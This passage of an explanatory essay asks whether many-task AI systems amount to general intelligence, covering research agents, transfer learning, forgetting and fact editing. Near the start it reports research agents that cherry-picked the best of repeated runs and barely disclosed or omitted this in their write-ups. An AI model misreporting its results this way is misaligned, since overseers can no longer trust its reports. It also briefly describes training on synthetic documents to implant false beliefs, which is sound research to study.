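Sol reached 35 per cent on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. In similar running time it reached only 15 per cent, apparently by copying known techniques. Owen and Bye conclude that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

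Both write-ups made the results look better than they were, because the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes even a useless method look good. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the weights) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

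The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original method. So agents can have trouble even with a known method when it is new and hard to implement.

SDPO is a demanding standard, though. Its inventors published it because it worked, and many human teams with 3,000 hours of processor time would have found nothing as good. We can't tell from this result how the agents compare with an ordinary researcher.

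Other experiments have made that comparison, and the agents did better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattering the user. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers' methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap in safety and the people 20 per cent. The agents' methods also worked on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents also did better than people at finding ways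 to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it.

Having a score to show whether an idea worked may have helped Anthropic's agents, which could propose a fix, measure it and try again, but it can't be enough to explain the difference because Epoch's task had a score too. The agents were also compared with very different human work: eight hours of research in Anthropic's case and a successful research paper in Epoch's. Eight hours is very little time for research, so the Anthropic result is better evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply than that they are better researchers than people.

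Agents have done badly when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers behind each original paper then marked the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

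The agents had little trouble with the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed people for little more than a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to write more clearly. Their first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas.

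But the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak experiments. An engineer would make the same mistake if they tried one remedy for the Wolof recogniser on twenty recordings, saw no improvement and concluded that the problem had no solution. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later identified. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

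Two papers are a small sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores may already be out of date.

### Choosing the task

People chose the task in all of these experiments. The same is true of OpenRSI, an early-stage project intended to test agents on much larger training runs, some using about 20,000 hours of processor time. Each agent starts from a human recipe and tries to improve its score on a fixed measure.

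Companies describe a smaller human role in their own laboratories. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" in its work with Claude. But that percentage counts every decision equally, however important it is. The decision to build a Wolof recogniser, for example, counts as one, even though hundreds of later decisions depend on it.

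How much it matters that people still choose the tasks depends on what choosing a task includes. An engineer who builds a speech recogniser because a hospital asked for one is no less intelligent than an engineer who thought of it herself. Drexler can therefore let people decide what they want and still call the machinery generally intelligent. His claim is harder to defend if people must also turn what they want into a task. If a good engineer were told only that doctors can't understand their Wolof-speaking patients, she would ask which mistakes are dangerous and where the recordings could come from. She might conclude that the hospital needs interpreters more than software. If machines can't do this, automated development covers only tasks for which somebody has already supplied data and a way to score the results, which is much less than "any new task".

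Drexler's argument also depends on machines that can invent recipes, at least for tasks on which every published method fails, because his service for creating services otherwise could not create services for them. Someone who compares AI with a single person has less reason to demand this, since hardly anybody invents a new way of learning. A nurse who picks up Wolof on the wards learns it with the same brain that learned French. Someone making that comparison may care more about whether a system notices without being told that something is worth learning, as the nurse did.

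The nurse can also use her Wolof outside the wards, to read a letter or talk to a neighbour. An agent that trains a separate Wolof recogniser does not change the hospital's translation software, even if the agent needs little human help.

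## Does learning many tasks together make each task easier?

Learning tasks together can greatly reduce the number of examples each one needs, but only if the tasks have something learnable in common and learning one does not hurt performance on another. The toolkit trains every network from random weights, so its hundredth task needs as many examples as its first. This is a problem for Drexler's claim that automated development could handle any new task, because many tasks, such as transcribing medical conversations in Wolof, have few examples.

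### How sharing cuts the number of examples

Baxter (1995), in *Learning Model Bias*, worked out how large the saving can be. He considered a network that learns n tasks at once and uses the same features for all of them. Features are properties of the input that a network computes on the way to its answer, such as the strokes in a handwritten letter. The number of examples it needs then grows roughly as

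examples per task = a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples one task needs if the network already has good features, and b is the extra number needed to learn those features. A network that learns one task alone needs a + b examples.

Suppose that a is 100 and b is 10,000, ignoring constants. One task learned alone needs 10,100 examples. A hundred tasks learned together need 100 + 10,000/100 = 200 examples each, or 20,000 in total, while the toolkit, which learns each task separately, would need 1,010,000. Once the network has good features, another task of the same kind should need only about 100 examples.

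Baxter's longer paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), relates a and b to the layout of the network. The early layers, which all the tasks share, turn the input into features, and each task has its own small final layer. In his bound, a is proportional to the number of features and b to the number of weights in the shared layers. b can be much larger than a because the shared layers usually contain far more weights than a final layer. Baxter also proved that the number of examples needed has nearly the same form for a simplified network whose units only output yes or no, so the saving is not just the result of a loose bound.

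The result depends on strong assumptions. One set of features must suit all the tasks, and training must find it. The learner must also start with a limited range of possible features, because a network that treated every possible function as equally plausible would learn nothing from one task about the next, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. New tasks must come from the same source as the old ones. Even then, Baxter's guarantee for new tasks requires a number of training tasks proportional to b, which would mean thousands in the example above. In practice, far fewer may be enough. Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained features on 400 Japanese characters and found that they also worked for about 2,600 others, although the shared layers had several hundred thousand weights.

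A collection of adapters on one frozen base can reduce the training needed for each task by most of what a single model for all the tasks would, because the base has already learned the features. So when a new task needs little training, this shows that it can use what the network learned earlier, but not whether the earlier tasks benefit from the new one.

### How varied the tasks must be

A hundred tasks can still be too much alike. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, added a measure of diversity, ν, which is high when the training tasks between them depend on all the features. For n training tasks with m examples each, and a new task with m₀ examples, the avoidable error on the new task is at most about

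(1/ν) √((S + nT) / nm) + √(T / m₀)

S measures the complexity of the shared features, and T measures the complexity of the part specific to one task. The left-hand term is the error from imperfect features, and the right-hand term is the error in learning the new task with those features. If ν falls to a tenth of its value, each training task needs a hundred times as many examples to keep the left-hand term the same.

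Suppose a hospital trains a network on a hundred X-ray tasks that all concern the lungs, and noticing the thin lines that reveal a broken rib doesn't help with any of them. The network would then need little training to learn another lung task, but learning to find fractures could take nearly as much training as starting from scratch.

The proof also assumes that every task draws its inputs from the same pool, as when doctors ask different questions about the same scans. Sentences, X-rays and chess positions don't come from the same pool, so the bound doesn't apply to them, and we would have to run experiments to find out whether the single model's translation training would help with its chess.

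### How one task can damage another

Learning one task can make a network worse at another, which engineers call negative transfer. A single step of gradient descent shows how. Suppose a single model's translation loss has slopes of (4, 1) with respect to two shared weights, and its chess loss has slopes of (−1, 1). Training on both tasks adds the slopes to get (3, 2) and moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a small learning rate η, the translation loss falls by about 14η, since 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, but the chess loss rises by about η, since −1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = −1.

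A list of slopes like this is a gradient. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), two gradients conflict if their cosine similarity is negative, as it is here. The proposed remedy removes from each gradient g₁ the part that opposes the other gradient g₂:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

This turns the translation gradient (4, 1) into (2.5, 2.5), which is at right angles to the chess gradient, so a small step along the new gradient leaves the chess loss almost unchanged.

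*Recon* (2023) reports that methods of this kind make conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more common in others. It proposes instead finding the weights with the most conflict and giving each task its own copy of them, which moves a single model part of the way towards a collection of separate models.

Negative transfer can also come from learning the wrong habit. In experiments with visual puzzles and games, *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on a broad mix of tasks helped with new ones, while narrow training could hurt performance on them. In the worst cases, the network had learned a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong in the new task.

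Training on tasks one after another is riskier still, because the old task no longer contributes a gradient. If an engineer fine-tunes the single model on X-rays alone, each step changes whichever weights reduce the X-ray loss, including weights that translation depends on, and the X-ray loss doesn't measure the damage to translation. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly lost the sums it had learned first. The toolkit and the collection avoid the problem as long as each task has its own weights.

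### From copied layers to a single network

Transfer between deep networks was first widely used in image recognition. In 2014 Jason Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 categories in half and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its early layers into a new network for the other half. When they froze the copied layers, the first two worked about as well as layers trained for the new task, but later layers transferred less well. When they kept training the copied layers, the new network did slightly better than one trained from scratch. Reusing layers this way produces a collection of networks that all derive from the same original network.

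In 2017 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues at Google trained one network, the MultiModel, on eight tasks: recognising images, captioning them, transcribing speech, parsing sentences, and translating in both directions between English and German and between English and French. It performed well below the best specialised systems, but joint training helped the tasks with little data. The network parsed 11.7 per cent of sentences entirely correctly when trained on parsing alone, and 14.5 per cent when trained on all eight tasks. Adding only the image-recognition task, ImageNet, raised the figure to 12.7 per cent, although photographs have no obvious connection with grammar. Perhaps some of the same calculations are useful for both tasks, or perhaps the photographs made it harder for the network to memorise its small set of parsed sentences.

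The benefit was much larger for obviously related tasks. In 2020 Google used its GShard software to train one network with 600 billion weights to translate 100 languages into English. The network averaged 44.3 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, while separate networks for each language averaged 30.8. Languages with little data gained most. Size explains part of the difference, because each separate network had only 0.4 billion weights. But a single network with 2.3 billion weights, far fewer than the separate networks' combined 40 billion, averaged 36.9.

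OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, could do some new tasks without further training. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, it scored 71.8 after seeing 32 examples of each task in its prompt. BERT-Large, an older model that researchers had fine-tuned on much more data, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. So pretraining had reduced the number of examples needed for a passable result to a few dozen, though a very good result still took thousands. The examples in the prompt didn't change GPT-3's weights, so the next user would have to supply them again.

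DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one set of 1.2 billion weights to play video games, caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm, among some 600 tasks. But Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, points out that it generally did worse than models built for one purpose. DeepMind also tested whether Gato's pretraining helped it learn new control tasks. The pretraining helped with some, but not with an Atari boxing game that looked very different from the rest of its training data. Gato showed that one network can perform hundreds of tasks, but it is harder to make learning some tasks help with others.

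### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Companies train language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers. If this training improves the models' reasoning in general, they should also get better at other subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains in mathematics had not carried over to other subjects. They then ran a controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for correct final answers.

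The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on a programming test and from 42.6 to 57.7 on graduate-level science questions, and it followed instructions as well as before. The copy that imitated solutions fell to 21.9 per cent on programming, and its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2 to 42.3. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model practises on its own attempts, so training adjusts what it already tends to do, whereas imitation makes it write more like another model.

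A follow-up by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, had less encouraging results. It used the same base model and mathematics problems, and added Google's Gemma 3.

| Score, per cent | Qwen before | Qwen after reinforcement learning | Qwen after imitation | Gemma before | Gemma after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
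| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Calling outside tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Across 14 tests outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on eight and Gemma's on only four. The same training data can therefore help one model and harm another.

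Some of the transfer in the earlier experiment may also have come from how it measured the starting point. Before training, Qwen scored 10.7 per cent on a test of planning in Huan and colleagues' experiment and 54.3 per cent in Cheng and colleagues'. After training, it scored about 65 per cent in both. A model that can solve a problem may still score almost nothing if it writes the answer in the wrong format. Training that corrects the format then raises the score even if the model is no better at planning.

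Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original model might have used it in a larger sample. Training helps in another subject if the strategies that work in mathematics also work there, but it makes the model worse if that subject needs a strategy that training has made rare.

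In one question, Qwen was asked for five facts about axolotls. The original model correctly made a single request to an outside tool. After mathematics training, it made the same request but failed because it then invented further exchanges and repeated the request. Continuing to work often helps in mathematics, but this task required the model to stop after one request.

Training on other subjects can also improve a model's mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on logic puzzles about who is lying raised its mathematics score from 36.4 to 60.6 per cent, nearly as large a gain as training on mathematics itself produced (from 40.6 to 66.3). These puzzles teach no algebra, so the model had presumably learned most of the mathematics in pretraining and needed only some practice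 in using it. Training on mathematics helped much less with logic, raising the logic score from 21 to 30 per cent, whereas training on logic raised it to 98.

The most useful subject to train on also varies between experiments. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains for nine of twelve pairs of subjects. Training on mathematics helped all the other subjects, while training on database queries made performance on mathematics worse. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, mathematics was the least helpful of the four subjects for science.

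These results support the view that learning carries over between subjects to a modest degree. Pretraining gives a model knowledge and strategies that it can use in many subjects, and practice in one subject can make them easier to use in another. The toolkit cannot carry learning over in this way. But practice in mathematics made the single model worse at following instructions, which should not have happened if it had learned one general reasoning skill and applied it everywhere.

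### Can one robot learn from another?

Robots are a harder test, because the same task needs different movements from different bodies. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. *Physical AI* (2026) recounts that a model trained on the pool, RT-1-X, beat the original methods in four of five settings where data were scarce. Where data were plentiful, it did not beat RT-1, a model trained for one kind of robot. We would expect this from Baxter's formula, because a robot with enough examples to learn good features by itself gains little from learning them jointly with other robots.

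More recent models transfer whole skills. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion weights from the American company Physical Intelligence. Using a robot that had never trained on folding laundry, the model folded a T-shirt as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot. The training data included failures and clumsy attempts, which would normally teach a model to average good and bad behaviour. The developers avoided this by labelling each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, so that they could later ask the model for a fast attempt without mistakes.

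Robots can also learn from recordings of people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated a person wearing cameras as one more kind of robot. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on an equal mix of human recordings of a new task and robot recordings of the most similar known task. In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human data showed how to sort them by colour. With robot data alone, the robot sorted 57 per cent of eggs correctly, little better than chance. Adding the human data raised this to 78 per cent. It also raised the robot's success rate at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 per cent.

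The human recordings helped only if the model had first trained on a wide enough variety of robots, places and tasks, which fits the theory's emphasis on diversity. As the variety increased, the network's representations of human and robot movements also became more alike. This is some evidence that the network had learned features that were not specific to any one body. Experiments on networks' internals can test this more directly.

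Transfer can still fail when the bodies are too different. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that pooling data helped four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data. Two-legged robots did much worse than when trained alone, but only when the pool contained many poor performances. Similar bodies make transfer easier. In *X-Box* (2026), a controller pretrained on three humanoid robots learned to copy movements with a fourth from about 20 minutes of recordings, and was more accurate than one trained from scratch.

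The toolkit could not have moved laundry folding to a new robot without new demonstrations for that robot. A collection of networks could have done so only if they were built on a base already trained on data from many different robots. The robot results are therefore the best evidence here that shared weights can do something shared tools can't.

### Adding a task without losing the others

A system in everyday use can't learn all its tasks at once, because people keep thinking of new ones. The order in which a single model learns them therefore matters. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on science questions. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4 per cent. A model that learned mathematics first and science second scored 40.8 per cent.

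Mixing the subjects worked better than training on them in the bad orders. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4 per cent in mathematics, 40.0 in science and 95.4 in logic. Models trained on only one of these subjects scored 82.8, 38.3 and 88.1 respectively. Engineers use the same idea, called rehearsal, when they add old examples to the training data for a new task. But they must still have the old examples, and the work grows with the number of tasks. The 101st task may need only 100 new examples, but the network must also keep training on examples from the first 100 tasks.

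Another approach penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains on

loss = new-task loss + λ Σ F (w − w_old)²

For each weight, w_old is its value after the old task, F estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can then change unimportant weights freely, but it may be unable to learn a new task that requires changing the protected ones. Engineers can also add new weights for each task, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes, but the network then grows with every task.

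Han, Song and Park (2026) found a simpler fix for some of the damage. In *A Deafening Silence*, they froze different parts of language models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the weights that produce words rarely seen in the new data. Each training step makes the word that came next more likely, and so makes the rest of the vocabulary less likely. A model that trains only on Korean text therefore keeps making words that never occur in it less likely. Their fix, a one-line change to the training procedure, removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven settings, without making the new material harder to learn. Adding rehearsal raised this to about 80 per cent in a test with Korean, so some forgetting remained.

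The surest way to protect a model's old skills is to leave its weights unchanged. *DYNA* (2026) stores new facts in an external database that the language model can search, so learning a fact can't erase anything. Any task that uses the database can draw on the fact, which makes this a limited form of sharing. But a model can't look up a skill such as recognizing Wolof words in a noisy ward. The hospital could train an adapter for that skill on top of a frozen base model. This would preserve the base model's French, but training on Wolof couldn't improve it.

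## Can a system do many tasks without one understanding behind them?

The main objection to calling shared machinery generally intelligent is that the system as a whole can do many things without a single understanding that connects them. A hospital, for example, could give each of its tasks a separate network or adapter and get good results from all of them, even if nothing learned in one task was ever used in another. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, contains an early version of this objection.

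### Imitating a lawyer

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably take over most difficult mental work well before any single system could do nearly all of it. He thought this might happen because deep learning succeeds wherever there is plenty of data but doesn't learn to reason in general ways. For example, a network trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, yet not understand law as people do. If parliament abolished a type of contract, a lawyer who read about the change could adjust her advice the same day, in letters, negotiations and court, while the network might need many new documents in which other lawyers had already adjusted theirs.

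Ngo also argued that some tasks don't split into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and his own background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He accepted that a system can have parts, as the brain does, but objected to giving each part a role that people can specify or at least understand, because engineers often get better results by training the whole system together and letting the divisions form during training.

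Third, he argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it should be cheaper to build those faculties once, in a single system that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do. Baxter's formula supports this. Lower cost gives companies a reason to merge their services, but it doesn't show that separate services can't be generally intelligent.

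In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Ngo distinguished two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, engineers train a system for each task. He compared this to electricity, a general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from broad experience and can then do new tasks with little or no training on them, much as people do jobs that did not exist when their brains evolved. Ngo thought running a company would need the second approach, because nobody can practise it thousands of times and each decision depends on many other things.

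The toolkit is clearly task-based. The single model might have one understanding behind its tasks, but training one network on translation, X-rays and chess might instead produce three skills that have little in common.

### A machine made of stored answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and types the next line. It would pass any typed test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

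Block's machine shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee understanding, but nobody could build it. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of 1,000 letters. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real network must therefore use the same weights for a great many conversations. Those shared weights could encode one understanding, or many rules of thumb that each cover a few cases.

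### One drug interaction in three tasks

Suppose researchers discover that a common blood-pressure pill and a common antibiotic, taken together, can slow the heart dangerously after about two days. A hospital uses an AI system to translate its leaflets and patients' messages, suggest diagnoses and schedule appointments. The discovery matters to all three tasks. If the system has shared understanding, meaning knowledge held once and usable wherever it applies, it should pass four tests.

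| Test | What the hospital's system should do |
|---|---|
| Reuse: a fact learned in one task is used in another | Learn of the interaction from diagnosis cases, then schedule an early heart check for anyone starting both drugs |
| Correction: a change spreads to every task | When researchers find that only the slow-release pill is dangerous, update the diagnoses, appointments and leaflets |
| Combination: knowledge from two tasks meets in a third | Give an urgent appointment to a patient on the antibiotic who mentions the pill by a local name that the system has met only in translation |
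| Agreement: answers match across formats | Name the antibiotic when asked about the pill, name the pill when asked about the antibiotic, and tick the right box on a form |

Three separate networks can't pass the reuse test on their own, but with a shared database of drug interactions they could pass some of these tests without sharing any weights. The single model might pass them all, but experiments show that sharing weights is not enough to ensure that it will.

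### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models fail a very simple version of the agreement test. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 wordings of each. When a question gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in the training sentences, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time. When a question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time.

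GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but for the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Yet a model can easily reverse a fact given in its prompt, so the problem isn't a lack of logic.

The cause is probably that models are trained to predict the next word. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence with A before B directly trains the model to predict B from A, but not A from B. A model trained on reports that mention the pill first might therefore be unable to name it when a doctor asks about the antibiotic.

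The problem is much smaller in newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first gave it the original passage up to the answer. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the original order and 74 per cent when the order was reversed. Letting it reason before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

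GPT-5 usually stores the fact but sometimes can't retrieve it. This is still a failure of agreement, since a model may pick the right answer from a list but be unable to produce it without the list. The experiment also isn't a direct repeat of the earlier one. Wikipedia's facts appear all over the internet, probably in both orders, whereas a new drug interaction might appear in only a few reports.

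Engineers can largely remove the reversal problem by sometimes hiding the first half of a fact during training and making the model fill it in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained one model this way on facts about fictional celebrities, and it answered 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions correctly. But they found little sign inside the network of a single fact that served both the original and the reversed question, and the results looked more like two separate entries. If so, a later correction to one entry might leave the other unchanged, so testing whether a correction changes both answers is stricter than testing whether the answers agree.

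### Correcting a fact everywhere

Researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing a small part of the network's weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked what else changes as a result. If a model is edited to say that the footballer Lionel Messi now plays for Inter Miami, it should also change its answers about his league and the country he lives in, but not about his mother. They tested three editing methods on five models, using 5,000 edits. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did badly on most tests of its consequences, though larger models did better. The most successful method put the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

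An edited hospital system might therefore say that the ordinary pill is safe while still scheduling heart checks for everyone who takes it.

Correcting a model through its prompt can fail too. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 problems that each needed several facts. One asked where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which a model will get wrong if it thinks Rishi Sunak is still in office. The researchers gave each model the correct facts it lacked, but this helped surprisingly little. The models sometimes did worse than with no corrections, and their results fell as the number of corrections grew. In some answers they ignored the new facts, and in others they used them but reasoned badly. The models included OpenAI's o4-mini and several small open models, all well behind today's best, so the problem may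 now be less severe.

A more thorough method is to train a model on thousands of artificial news stories and textbook passages that take the new fact for granted. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes using 10,000 documents for each fact, whereas a doctor might need to read about the interaction only once. Under pressure from a user, models trained this way stuck to the fact better than models that read it in the prompt.

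This kind of training also shows that a model's existing knowledge may have little effect on what it learns. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model from Meta rated many of the artificial documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. A person who recognised a document as fake would normally disregard it, but gradient descent adjusts the weights to predict the document better whether it is true or not.

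### Putting two facts together

The combination test is close to an experiment by Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught six open models, with about 1 to 8 billion weights, facts about drugs and genes that the models had hardly known. For example, they might teach a model that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this gene. They then asked which drug targets a gene expressed in embryos.

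The models recalled about 99 per cent of the individual facts but correctly answered only 8 to 18 per cent of these two-step questions. Larger models had the same problem. The models correctly named a gene or protein that two drugs had in common 77 to 87 per cent of the time, but that task is easier because the answer is often one the model has already learned to give to each half of the question.

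Dai and colleagues then copied the network's representation of the starting item from one layer to another. This added no new information, but it raised the score on two-step questions to between 32 and 54 per cent. They chose the layers that worked best, so these scores are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice. Still, the facts were clearly in the network. A network calculates one layer at a time, so a fact that becomes available in a late layer comes too late for a step in a middle layer. Training the middle layer to resemble the later one nearly doubled a Qwen model's score.

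A model that writes out its reasoning may avoid some of this difficulty. If it writes that the local name refers to the blood-pressure pill, that sentence becomes part of its prompt, where it can use facts more flexibly. But it must first identify the name as worth looking into, and a program for making appointments may have nothing that triggers this step.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

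Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams designed for people can be misleading when AI takes them. An exam works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If someone thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, a question or two will expose the mistake. A model may misunderstand in ways that no examiner has thought of, and so answer the usual questions correctly without understanding the concept. They called this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

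"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. But they failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to write an example of a concept they had just defined, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that the verse didn't rhyme.

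In another test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether their own example was correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, in fewer than 2 per cent. But when models wrote, answered and graded new questions about concepts from a standard exam, o3-mini's grades were inconsistent with its answers about 33 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be very consistent on one kind of task and inconsistent on another.

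These results don't make clear how far models differ from people. Plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but a stronger test would have given people the same questions. All the models they tested are also old now, so the failure rates are out of date. But the argument about exams still applies. A high score on a law exam is good evidence that a person understands law, because we know how people who don't understand it tend to fail.

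### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately because he found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law:

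F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it did not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that was given the masses and positions directly. The network had learned something useful for predicting orbits but not forces, so it failed the reuse test.

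They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked them to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the task partly tested whether the models would recognise them as forces.

Results from the board game Othello were more encouraging. A network that had learned to predict moves often made mistakes when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board. But the wrong boards usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the network seems to have learned roughly as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. That knowledge still helped with another task, judging which player had more pieces. A transformer pretrained on moves learned to do this with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent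 for one trained from scratch.

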